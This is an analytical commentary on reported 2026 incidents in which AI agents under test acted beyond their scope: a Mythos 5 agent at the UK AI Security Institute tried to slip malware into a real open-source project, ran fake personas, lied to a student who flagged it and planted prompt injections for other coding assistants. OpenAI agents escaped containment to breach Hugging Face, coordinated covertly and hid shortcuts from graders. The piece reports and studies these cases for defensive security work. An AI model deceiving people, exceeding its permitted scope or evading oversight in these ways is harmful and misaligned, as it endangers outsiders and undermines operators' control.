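# Commentary on AI agent risk after the UK AI Security Institute's Mythos 5 incident

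## The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted on the open internet against people and organisations that had no part in the test. Nearly all of these agents ran on Mythos 5, a model that the American company Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. One of them tried to get malicious code into real open-source software and invented people to vouch for it. In October and November, commentators cited this and similar incidents to argue that the main risk of AI agents is moving from what they can see to what they can do unprompted. That argument relies heavily on what happened over four days in July, under unusual test conditions.

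### Agents and the institute that tests them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account, to pursue a goal over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent reads the result of each step and picks the next one, often for hours and with nobody checking the steps. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines agents by that independence.

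Every task has a scope, which covers the systems and people the agent may interact with and the actions it may take. An unsanctioned action is one outside that scope that nobody authorised. Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given, and developers try to instil it in training. A safety classifier is a separate filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests or outputs, so switching it off does not change the model's training.

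AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It tests the most capable models to find risks before their public release, and it measures how well they can hack. The simplest hacking test is a single puzzle, but a puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. One of its earlier ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

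### How AISI set up the test

The July exercise compared an existing range with a new one, with 122 attempts in total across the two. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the blog post that disclosed the incident, is slightly confusing because it first describes a single challenge run 122 times and later refers to seven models on two ranges. The technical report released with the post, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes 122 attempts "on two of AISI's cyber challenges". Both challenges were versions of a range that AISI named "Doing Life". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the two versions as DL-v1 and the more difficult DL-v2.

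The agents worked on their own inside virtual machines, isolated from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI gave them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking requests, so that it could measure the most the models could do without the classifiers limiting them.

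AISI described both choices as common practice in tests of frontier models. Willison was surprised that network access was unrestricted, and thought that with the classifiers also off, the outcome was "entirely unsurprising". He is right about the network, since none of these agents could have reached anyone outside the test without it. The classifiers seem different to me, because turning them off lets an attack through but doesn't give an agent any reason to aim it at someone outside the test.

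Two gaps in the set-up also mattered. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. The agents also worked without anyone watching them. AISI's general security monitoring could detect odd traffic after the fact, but AISI had nothing that could block an action before it took effect.

### The attack on an open-source project

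The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent had to break into the simulated network, and it searched the public internet for terms connected with the range's fictional setting. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, coincidental matches led it to two real developers and a real software project with no link to AISI. One developer's email address also happened to use a domain that the agent had already seen in the network records of its test environment. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically download and run the project's next release, which would give whoever controlled the project's code a way into the range.

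This is how a supply-chain attack works: it plants malicious code in software that others will install and trust. Even careful users can be hit, because the update comes from a source that has always been reliable, and one successful attack can reach all of them at once. Reuters (2026) cites as precedents the NotPetya attack that paralysed Ukrainian institutions in 2017 and the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, through which Russian spies got into US government networks.

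The agent targeted myNetwork, a network-scanning program. Its code is on GitHub, a site where developers publish software that anyone can read and propose changes to. A proposed change, called a pull request, goes into the program only if the project's maintainer accepts it, so the agent needed a person's approval.

The agent hid the malicious code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It researched the developers, wrote to them under invented names and pressed for the change to go through. Some of the messages carried malicious files, and AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. The agent also left hidden instructions on GitHub for any AI coding assistant that read the page, a technique called prompt injection.

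Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had been rejected from more than 20 internships that summer and was looking for projects to help with so that he would have something to show employers. He noticed that the bug fix contained malware and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that its code was harmless. Then a supposed engineer in Germany commented from a second account that she had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The same agent ran both accounts and timed their comments so that the second would look independent.

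Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The agent edited its earlier posts to look innocent and falsely claimed that the malware was left over from private testing. Demir thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and learned that it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

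The maintainer closed the pull request. Their only public statement is on the project's page, where they confirmed that the change contained malware and said they had rejected it "for security reasons". Reuters could not reach them. In AISI's short version, a human maintainer caught the code and refused it. This omits that a passing student caught it first and that the maintainer refused it after his warning. It is not known whether the maintainer would have refused it without the warning.

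It is harder to determine how far the agent's reasoning treated these people as real. AISI called the picture mixed in August and returned to the question in a later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

### What other agents did

Agents in other runs took less serious, sometimes odd, actions. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub credentials in a public place, and agents in other runs found them and took over the account. When GitHub suspended the account, an agent posed as a human to appeal the decision. Agents also used a shared page to leave instructions for one another. AISI had set up these runs as separate attempts and meant to keep the agents apart.

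According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six outside internet services, getting past four of the checks meant to keep out automated sign-ups. It also used such services to expose its attack tools to the public internet, and Mythos 5 exposed tools in a similar way in four runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's target was still the simulated network, and its attack failed. It did nothing to real people comparable to what Mythos 5 did.

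### Detection, shutdown and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

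Later that day AISI cut off its own staff's access to the models, and it briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. SC Media lists the suspended models as Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI then reviewed all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with.

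AISI published the blog post and the technical report on 4 August. It was the third such disclosure in two weeks, after one by OpenAI on 21 July and one by Anthropic on 30 July. AISI thought its case differed mainly because the agent had deceived people, while the earlier cases had centred on agents reaching real computer systems. It wrote that it had never seen deception this severe aimed at a real person "unprompted, in the real world". Reuters published Demir's name and his side of the story on 20 August. AISI arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident, and in November Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for the review. By then AISI had searched its older test transcripts for similar behaviour and begun to tighten its security.

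### The counts

The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI attributed 2 of them to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 to Mythos 5, so the Mythos 5 actions came from the other nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

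About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, but that is a poor guide to how often the model would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI grouped the 19 into a few connected behaviours. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that others had left. AISI declined to estimate how likely the behaviour would be under other conditions. The comparison between models is more informative, since five of the seven did nothing of the kind in 44 runs, but even that is rough evidence because there were so few runs per model.

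### Harm, faulty prompts and commercial use

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it did find some limited effects. Code from one run executed in at least 53 isolated GitHub-operated environments, without escaping them or compromising GitHub's own systems. When Demir tested the malware, the agent could briefly run commands inside his isolated environment, but it took no credentials.

According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, AISI judged that earlier versions of the malicious code used in the attack on myNetwork could have compromised developers or users, but that the final version depended on an address inside the range and would not have worked anywhere else. AISI conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

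A clerical error was partly to blame. AISI had given some agents on DL-v2 the prompt it had written for DL-v1. Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this put the intended way into the network out of scope, so an agent that took the prompt literally had no permitted route. These agents could have stopped and reported the problem, but they looked for a way in through outsiders instead. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it also found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The error may well explain why the worst runs got as bad as they did, but it cannot explain all ten runs.

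AISI also stressed that the incident was not an escape. The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. AISI added that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested, and that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

That reassurance needs qualifying for Mythos 5, because some customers already use it without protections that the public version has. Anthropic supplies the model to invited organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing, and iTnews notes that it ships without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the generally available version. AISI's test differed from these customers' work more in its task and conditions than in the missing classifiers. The model was told to break into a network, it had an unrestricted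 internet connection, and in the worst runs its prompt ruled out the intended way in.

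## What the October and November commentary argued

Most of the commentary on AI agents in October and November started from a different incident. Earlier in July, agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Security executives, a researcher on defence technology and several technology writers used cases like this one to explain how the risk had changed. They disagreed a good deal, but together they supply the steps of the shift argument, the claim that the main risk of AI agents is moving from what agents can see to what they can do unprompted.

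### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, like AISI, was measuring how well its models could hack, but it had intended its agents to have no internet access. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, quotes two security specialists on how the agents got out and what they did next. Richard Ford, group chief technology officer at Integrity360, said the agents reached the internet through a package service (a source of ready-made software components) inside their closed test environment. They then used 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online.

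Anna Collard, an adviser to security chiefs at KnowBe4 Africa, described the break-in. The agents found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. They coordinated through a message board they had built. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one compromised component to having administrator rights over a cluster of another company's machines. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

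*Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) draws on findings about the incident that OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported in August. Successive generations of agents had discovered shared infrastructure through which they could communicate, and they called their joint effort the "collective". The unauthorised messages had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but nobody there understood their significance until a security alert in July set off a wider investigation.

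The Hugging Face and AISI incidents are evidence of different risks. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier and organised themselves on a large scale, whereas AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had given them and coordinated only loosely. But in the AISI incident, an agent deceived a particular person for hours and invented colleagues to back up the deception. A writer who relies only on Hugging Face therefore has strong evidence about containment but misses the best-documented case of an agent manipulating people.

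### Agents as software inside the organisation

Tredger, an editor at the South African technology news site ITWeb, gathered the views of six people. Khetan Gajjar, a field chief technology officer at the security company Mimecast, came closest to the shift argument. He said that besides defending the perimeter and watching for staff opening files they shouldn't, security leaders now have to govern software that is already inside the organisation, with valid credentials, direct access to sensitive systems and a mandate to act on its own at machine speed.

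Gajjar describes governing an agent as a matter of what it does with access it was deliberately given. This does differ from monitoring who reads which files, but Hugging Face is an awkward example of the difference. Although the agents were insiders at OpenAI, to Hugging Face they were intruders using credentials it had never issued to them, which is the kind of threat a perimeter is supposed to keep out. The developers in the AISI incident had not given the agent any access either. Gajjar's point applies much better to the organisation running an agent than to the outsiders the agent may harm.

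He argued that agents overstep because they pursue their goal and ignore the spirit of the organisation's policy. Unless someone forbids an action and enforces hard limits, agents "simply keep going until they hit a technical or commercial wall". He blamed the Hugging Face incident on weakly enforced limits on scope, budget and supervision, and thought the lack of a meaningful spending cap was an equally important warning sign. Much of this also fits the AISI incident, where the agents had neither explicit prohibitions nor live supervision.

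Agents differ in how readily they take unsanctioned actions, even when the technical limits are the same, so Gajjar went too far in saying that they have "no moral filter". Csernatoni reports that some of OpenAI's agents refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". In AISI's test, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action.

Collard's more worrying observation was that the transcripts show agents recognising that their actions were out of scope and carrying on anyway. If so, forbidding an action may not be enough, and organisations have to rely mainly on enforced limits. Ford's recommendations follow from this. He argued that a restriction counts only if it holds while an agent is actively probing it, so organisations should block outbound traffic at the network layer and issue credentials that expire within hours. He also pointed out that the Open Worldwide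 Application Security Project, which ranks the risks of AI applications, had moved "excessive agency" up three places to third in 2026. The industry uses that term for giving an agent more access than its task needs.

Warren Olivier, a regional vice-president at the data company Cloudera, similarly said the incident had exposed the danger of relying solely on a model's alignment, because an unconstrained agent will treat a network exploit as another logical way to finish its task. Ian van Rensburg of the security company Check Point said the individual vulnerabilities and tactics were well understood. He said the new element was the gap between what the agents did and what their operators intended, together with the scale on which the agents organised themselves.

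The people Tredger quotes still did not expect companies to give up on agents. Two months after the breach, the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. An IBM study found that 83% of the South African chief executives it surveyed were actively embedding AI across multiple workflows. Ford said his customers were now asking for AI agents to attack their systems under controlled conditions, to see what the agents could find.

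According to Collard, boards had changed what they ask before approving an agent. They now ask what it could reach if it tried, whether anyone watches it in real time instead of reviewing its output afterwards, and whether the vendor running the model can prove its own containment. Collard expects regulation to follow, including containment and monitoring standards for high-risk evaluations and a duty to disclose when a tester deliberately lowers a model's guardrails. Both requirements would have applied to AISI's July test.

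### Behaviour that no operator specified

Csernatoni's November essay appeared in *War on the Rocks*, a publication on defence and national security. She had already examined AI agents in a July paper with Pawlak for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institution. That paper described how Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that defenders could fix flaws before the capability spread. Such restrictions guard against the wrong people using a model, whereas the November essay is about agents that do things their legitimate operator never asked for.

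Csernatoni starts from OpenAI's explanation that much of the behaviour was reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued a good score in ways the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI also described "metagaming", where an agent reasons about the evaluation itself. She accepts this explanation but warns against reading human motives into the behaviour. A system that optimises for a good evaluation, finds a shortcut and expects to be graded may hide the shortcut simply because hiding it helps its score. She finds this more troubling than a story about rebellious machines because it means deception doesn't require malice.

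The account also applies to the AISI incident, with an adjustment for who was deceived. OpenAI's agents had a grader to deceive, while the Mythos 5 agent lied to a student and a maintainer who could block a change it was trying to make to their software. In both cases, concealment was useful for the task. That doesn't show how the agents understood the people or systems they were dealing with, which would take evidence of their reasoning from the transcripts.

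Csernatoni's most striking example is a group of agents she calls "kamikaze watchers". They planted hidden tripwires to observe a presumed grader and pass the results to other agents, knowing that this could end their runs. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its usefulness might already be near zero. Csernatoni argues that coordination between the agents produced patterns of behaviour that "no human operator seems to have specified in advance". She does not attribute loyalty or fear of death to them.

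This is the autumn commentary's clearest statement of the idea that agents act without instruction, though it is narrower than it may sound. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task but had not asked for the tripwires or the self-sacrifice. Whether such behaviour counts as "unprompted" depends on how much the original request covers.

Csernatoni's larger concern is who can take responsibility for such behaviour. She borrows the idea of a "Promethean gap" from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after the atomic bombings that humans could build things whose effects they could neither imagine nor take responsibility for. She argues that agents widen this gap because they adapt and coordinate at machine speed, while human institutions investigate afterwards. Agents also spread an action across models, operators, private companies, computing infrastructure and public authorities.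 A human may still be legally responsible but may have little practical ability to understand what is happening or step in.

She adds that institutions can investigate only as far as the leading AI companies choose to share their data. This gives the companies considerable power to define the risk and set the terms on which others examine it. She worries that the industry's recent calls to slow development could become a show of restraint. She recommends that defence establishments act before swarms of agents enter military chains of command.

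Johan Steyn, founder of AIforBusiness.net, made much the same complaint to Tredger, saying that in each of these cases the laboratory was "investigator, judge and defendant at once". The AISI incident only partly fits that description, because a government body ran the test and held the transcripts, so Anthropic couldn't decide what the public would learn about its model. But AISI was investigating its own failure, and bringing in METR was one way to address that conflict of interest.

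### Disagreement over what went wrong

Steyn also rejected the idea that agents are escaping human control. He thought human decisions were as much to blame for the failures as the technology, citing controls traded for speed, inadequate guardrails and a lack of independent oversight. A few weeks earlier, in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) had objected to the word "rogue", arguing that it treats software as a person.

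Steyn attributes the risk largely to how people set agents up. This is compatible with the shift argument, since an agent can do something nobody asked for because somebody left it the means. But if careless set-up is the main cause, better procedures might prevent most incidents without any improvement in the models. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) were similarly confident that established security controls could manage the threat.

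Mario Vuksan, a co-founder of the software-security company ReversingLabs, made a more direct challenge in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026). He argued that nearly all of the year's agent incidents involved the software supply chain, the network of components and services from which developers assemble their programs, and that this common feature had little to do with how capable the models were. He thought NVIDIA's new safety platform for agents enforced its rules in the right place but still needed to identify what it was letting through.

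Vuksan is right that the supply chain was the route, but it played a different part in each of the two July incidents. At OpenAI, a service that supplied components gave the agents a way out. In the AISI incident, the agent was the attacker, and the danger was to anyone who later installed the project's code. Checking what an agent downloads would not have stopped it from submitting a malicious change to someone else's software. His reading identifies a weak point that agents exploit but does not explain why they set out to exploit it.

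Cheah (2026), in *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, starts from the agents' incentives instead, and writes that security chiefs must view risk differently because of reward hacking. Cheah belongs to a working group on emerging trends at ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information systems. As the title suggests, an organisation can be a shortcut to an agent's goal without being its target. Hugging Face, for example, was a shortcut to a good result in someone else's test.

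The two developers in the AISI incident are an even better example. Nobody had a grudge against them or wanted anything they owned. The agent came across them by coincidence and mistook their project for a way into its target. Companies often plan their defences by asking who might want to attack them and why, which gives little warning of an agent that has no interest in the company and merely expects to find a solution to its task inside the company's systems.

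### Permissions that organisations already grant

Some writers focused less on the summer's incidents than on ordinary business use. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% of them let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything those agents do.

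These figures show that many agents have the power to act, but they don't measure how much damage the permitted actions could do, since sending a routine reminder and transferring money may both go through without sign-off. A complete record is also not enough to prevent harm. AISI had every message from its July test but reviewed them only after the agents had acted.

In *The Insider Problem*, Brown (2026), who writes a newsletter on technology strategy, discusses JPMorgan's limits on outside agents. On 13 October the American bank told analysts that it would not let these agents into customers' accounts to act for them. An agent can still read some data, such as a balance, through an approved connector, but it cannot send money or pay a bill. Brown describes such an agent as an insider that the bank did not hire and cannot scope. Brown recommends deciding how much damage a wrong model could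 do before letting an agent spread through an organisation.

JPMorgan's decision supports the shift argument less than it seems to. The bank's stated objection was to third parties logging in with customers' credentials, which is risky with or without AI. The bank is also piloting its own agent, Smart Cash, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money. So it is willing to let an agent act if the agent is its own. Its rule restricts actions more than reading, but it also protects the bank's commercial position, as Brown acknowledges.

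ITWeb's second piece, *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* (Francis, 2026), appeared on behalf of Global Micro Solutions, a company that builds AI systems. It cites no incident. The company's managing director, JJ Milner, told Francis that an agent is more like a user than an application, because it now has its own identity instead of borrowing everything from the person at the keyboard. He said people often don't know how much their accounts let them do, whereas agents quickly find out.

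Milner therefore wants companies to make agents continually prove what they are and why they are doing something, and to base their permissions on the answers. He also advises senior staff to experiment with agents on closed sets of data, and companies to weigh the likelihood and impact of agent risks against their other business risks. This is practical advice, but proof of identity has limits. AISI knew its agents' identities throughout the test, and an agent that wrongly believes an outsider is part of its task can give a sincere but false reason for its actions.

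Francis shares the premise that agents have become actors in their own right, but does not make the shift argument. Milner recommends extending established identity and access control methods to agents. He doesn't argue that the main danger has moved away from what agents can see, and he suggests restricting the data as a safe starting point for experiments.

### Dates and commercial interests

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 agents' behaviour on 23 October. The commentary falls on both sides of that date.

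| Published in 2026 | Writer | Main example | Position or commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Tredger | Hugging Face | Journalist; four of the six people quoted work for security companies |
| 12 October | Vuksan | The year's agent incidents | Co-founder of a software-security company |
| 20 October | Brown | JPMorgan's limits on outside agents | Newsletter author who offers technology advice |
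| 22 October | Zorz | Figures on agent permissions | Journalist at a security news site |
| 2 November | Cheah | Hugging Face | Member of an ISACA working group |
| 3 November | Csernatoni | Hugging Face | Policy researcher |
| 25 November | Francis | None | Writing for a company that builds AI systems |

The October writers could not have known the results of the two analyses. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in simulated replications Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. These findings would have supported Collard's claim that agents knowingly went out of scope, which was based on a different company's models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also noted that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in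 July but no longer is. AISI wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, which is close to what Ford and Olivier had told Tredger three weeks before.

The executives' claims deserve some caution because security companies benefit when customers believe their existing safeguards have stopped working. This commercial interest shows most in their diagnoses. Vuksan, whose company works on software supply chains, identified the supply chain as the common thread, and Milner, whose company helps businesses adopt AI, concluded that businesses should start experimenting. Their commercial interests don't make either of them wrong. Organisations can also block outbound traffic and shorten the life of credentials, as Ford advised, without buying anything from Ford's employer.

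### Earlier versions of the argument

The central distinction is that a chatbot can be wrong, but an agent can do something wrong. A United Nations University (UNU) blog post made this distinction before the July incidents, in a discussion of agents that can use tools, open files and act across digital environments. The point was about what agents are able to do and didn't depend on any agent having done something wrong.

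In August the news site Forkast described the AISI incident as confirmation that agents could be "architects of deception" as well as passive victims of attacks. Prompt injection is usually a danger to agents, but in July the Mythos 5 agent used it against other people's coding assistants.

In an essay published on 28 August by the Global Association of Risk Professionals, Nguyen (2026) treated the distinction between models and agents as a matter of authority: "A model produces content. An agent exercises delegated power." Nguyen argued that agents can easily end up with power that nobody delegated to them. A permission meant for a simulated environment may give access to the real one, or an agent may pursue a human's task by means the human didn't foresee. AISI's internet connection is a good example of both, since an agent used it to contact strangers.

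Other reports that month suggested a pattern. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* linked the AISI incident to earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which models without safety measures gained internet access during testing and then took malicious actions. Critics had accused the two companies of exaggerating the danger, and that accusation is harder to make against a government institute. By 9 September Moody had counted three major incidents. One was AISI's, and another involved OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated its administrator's username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.

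The distinction, the example and the pattern had all been published by October. Writers in October and November added detail from the August reports on Hugging Face and addressed the argument to the companies and defence ministries that would deploy agents themselves.

### The shift argument in premises

The argument is worth testing even if no single writer held every part of it. Its steps, and the people who supplied them, are as follows.

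1. AI agents now hold the power to act. Gajjar gives the fullest version in Tredger's article, where agents have valid credentials, direct access and a mandate to work autonomously. Nguyen and UNU had made the same point earlier, and Zorz reports how often organisations let agents act without sign-off.

2. Agents have used that power in ways that nobody instructed. Csernatoni argues this from the coordination among OpenAI's agents, and Collard from their decision to continue after recognising that they were out of scope. For Mythos 5 the claim comes from AISI itself. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that AISI considered the incident its clearest case of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour without specific instruction.

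3. This keeps happening. The Decoder and Moody both place the AISI incident in a series, and Steyn too speaks of several cases.

Gajjar concludes that safeguards built around access to information are not enough. He says security leaders must now govern what agents do as well as watch who opens which files.

The conclusion also assumes that controls on information don't already limit actions. They sometimes do, because a password is both information and a means of acting, and better protection of 14 credentials would have made the attack on Hugging Face harder. Even if the old safeguards are insufficient, it doesn't follow that the *main* risk has moved. Showing that would require comparing the harm agents do by acting with the harm they do by exposing data, and the three premises don't include that comparison.

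## From what an agent can see to what it can do

The first premise of the shift argument is that AI agents can now take actions. How much difference this makes depends on what existing safeguards were built to prevent. Many were built when the main worry about a language model was that it would reveal something it shouldn't.

### Leaks and the safeguards against them

A model that can only read a company's internal files and answer employees' questions can still do harm if it tells someone about a colleague's salary or an unannounced merger. Employees can also leak confidential files themselves by uploading them to an outside AI service. *Shadow AI agent attacks and what you can do today*, by the security company Mimecast, cites a 2023 data breach at Samsung involving ChatGPT as an example, and estimates that 20% of files uploaded to AI tools expose sensitive data.

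An outsider can deliberately cause a leak through prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can add to that text can therefore try to give the model instructions. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to include the customer list in the model's next answer.

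An attacker has more chances to plant instructions when a model reads more sources. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn in joint guidance that a web search can bring hostile instructions into the text a model is working from. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a July report by the security company Check Point that detections of longer malicious injections had risen roughly fivefold.

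Companies responded largely with safeguards they already used for people. They label documents by sensitivity so that software can keep the confidential ones away from the model. They limit which files each account can open, and they block outgoing messages that contain card numbers or passages from labelled documents.

The limits on accounts follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires. A model that answers questions about holiday policy needs access to the staff handbook but not the payroll. If it can't open the payroll, an injected instruction to reveal salaries will fail even if the model tries to follow it. Least privilege is therefore more dependable than any safeguard that relies on the model recognising a trick.

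### What each new tool adds

If the company now lets the model send email, the model can mislead people inside and outside the company. The filter will stop an email that contains the customer list, but not one in which the model pretends to be a colleague and asks the recipient to open a file, because that email contains nothing confidential.

Least privilege helps here only if somebody applies it carefully. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Even a narrow permission to email suppliers allows dishonest emails as well as honest ones. A permission usually covers a type of action, but whether a particular action is in scope depends on its purpose and whom it affects.

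An agent that can create accounts can acquire identities that its operator never issued. The operator's access limits apply to its own accounts, so they have no effect on an account the agent opens on someone else's website. The agent can also pose as several people at once, as the Mythos 5 agent did when it used a second account to vouch for its first.

The website has trouble compensating for this. Stojan reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against automated abuse. Of the agent sessions that Arkose classified as legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. Blocking all agents would be a poor solution, since Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate.

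The ability to run code is probably the biggest step. An email tool does one job, but a code runner can do almost anything the machine's permissions allow, so the company can no longer learn much about what the agent can do from a list of its approved tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives the example of an agent that summarises job applicants' CVs and can send sensitive data out of the company once someone gives it a general-purpose scripting tool. A filter that searches for card numbers may well miss them if a short script has encoded them.

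Code can also do damage without exposing any data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that can write to any part of a computer's file system so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that could have revealed an intrusion. The insider had no authority to delete the logs, but the agent's permissions allowed it. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for cases like this, where someone gets a more privileged program to act for them.

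Finally, the agent may be able to submit code to a project that other people use, which makes a supply-chain attack possible. The operator's access limits don't apply to the computers where that code will run. The confidentiality filter won't flag the code either, because the code contains no secrets and writing code is the agent's job. The remaining check is the maintainer who reviews the change, and an attacker will write it to look harmless.

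Tools also make prompt injection more dangerous. A hidden instruction could make the read-only model give a bad answer or leak information, but it can make an agent take any action its tools allow. One agent can also pass the instruction to another. In another of Infosecurity Magazine's examples, a research agent reads a malicious web page and passes its instructions to a trusted financial agent, which causes an unintended disclosure.

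Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, quotes a test from a Forbes article: if an agent can execute code, change a configuration or call an API (an interface through which one program controls another), it has privileges that a company must manage like any privileged user's.

### Harm from public information

The Mythos 5 agent that attacked myNetwork needed no confidential information. It found its target through a public search, and the project's code and the developers' profiles were public too. Open-source software depends on strangers proposing changes, so an ordinary GitHub account was enough to submit a malicious one. Neither data labels nor a filter for confidential material would have stopped this attack.

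The agent's prompt injections were public text too. The technical report that Willison quotes includes one hidden in what looked like a routine bug report about an app crashing on startup, with instructions for any AI agent sorting the reports to reproduce the bug by running a setup script. The attacking agent also posed as a bot and left a message falsely telling the next AI agent that the malicious change had been approved and was waiting to be added.

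The harm such text can do depends on the tools of the agent that reads it. An assistant that can only summarise bug reports might produce a misleading summary, but one that can run commands might run the attacker's script on its owner's computer.

Least privilege still works, but companies have to apply it to actions as well as files. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. Downloading tools from a few known sites doesn't require permission to register accounts or post messages, and a connection limited to those sites would have prevented the attack on myNetwork.

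Fetching is hard to separate from sending, because when an agent requests a web page, the address it asks for can carry data to whoever runs the site. An agent that can only read web pages can therefore still leak information unless its operator also limits which sites it can reach.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at startup, and rely on the result from then on. An action that was acceptable at startup may no longer be acceptable after the agent has read a stranger's instructions.

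### A worked example of scale

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 500 agents that each take 200 actions a day, or 100,000 in total. If 1 action in 10,000 is out of scope, the company has 10 out-of-scope actions a day. Each agent takes one only about once every 50 days, so an employee who works with a single agent could reasonably think it reliable.

Some of these actions do little lasting damage because somebody can reverse them. The expected number that nobody can reverse is:

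number of agents × actions per agent × out-of-scope rate × (1 − share that can be undone)

With the same 500 agents, the daily figures are as follows.

| Out-of-scope rate | Out-of-scope actions a day | Permanent if 50% can be undone | Permanent if 90% can be undone | Permanent if 99% can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

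Raising the share of actions that can be undone from 90% to 99% helps as much as making the agents ten times more reliable. A company may find it easier to raise that share, since it can decide which actions its agents take but usually depends on a developer for the model.

An action that can be undone still does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. If 90% of the 10 daily out-of-scope actions are reversible but staff catch only half of those, 5.5 a day are never undone. Out-of-scope actions are hard to catch because they are so rare. Software that flags 9 out of 10 of them, and wrongly flags 1% of the roughly 100,000 other actions, would produce 9 correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones.

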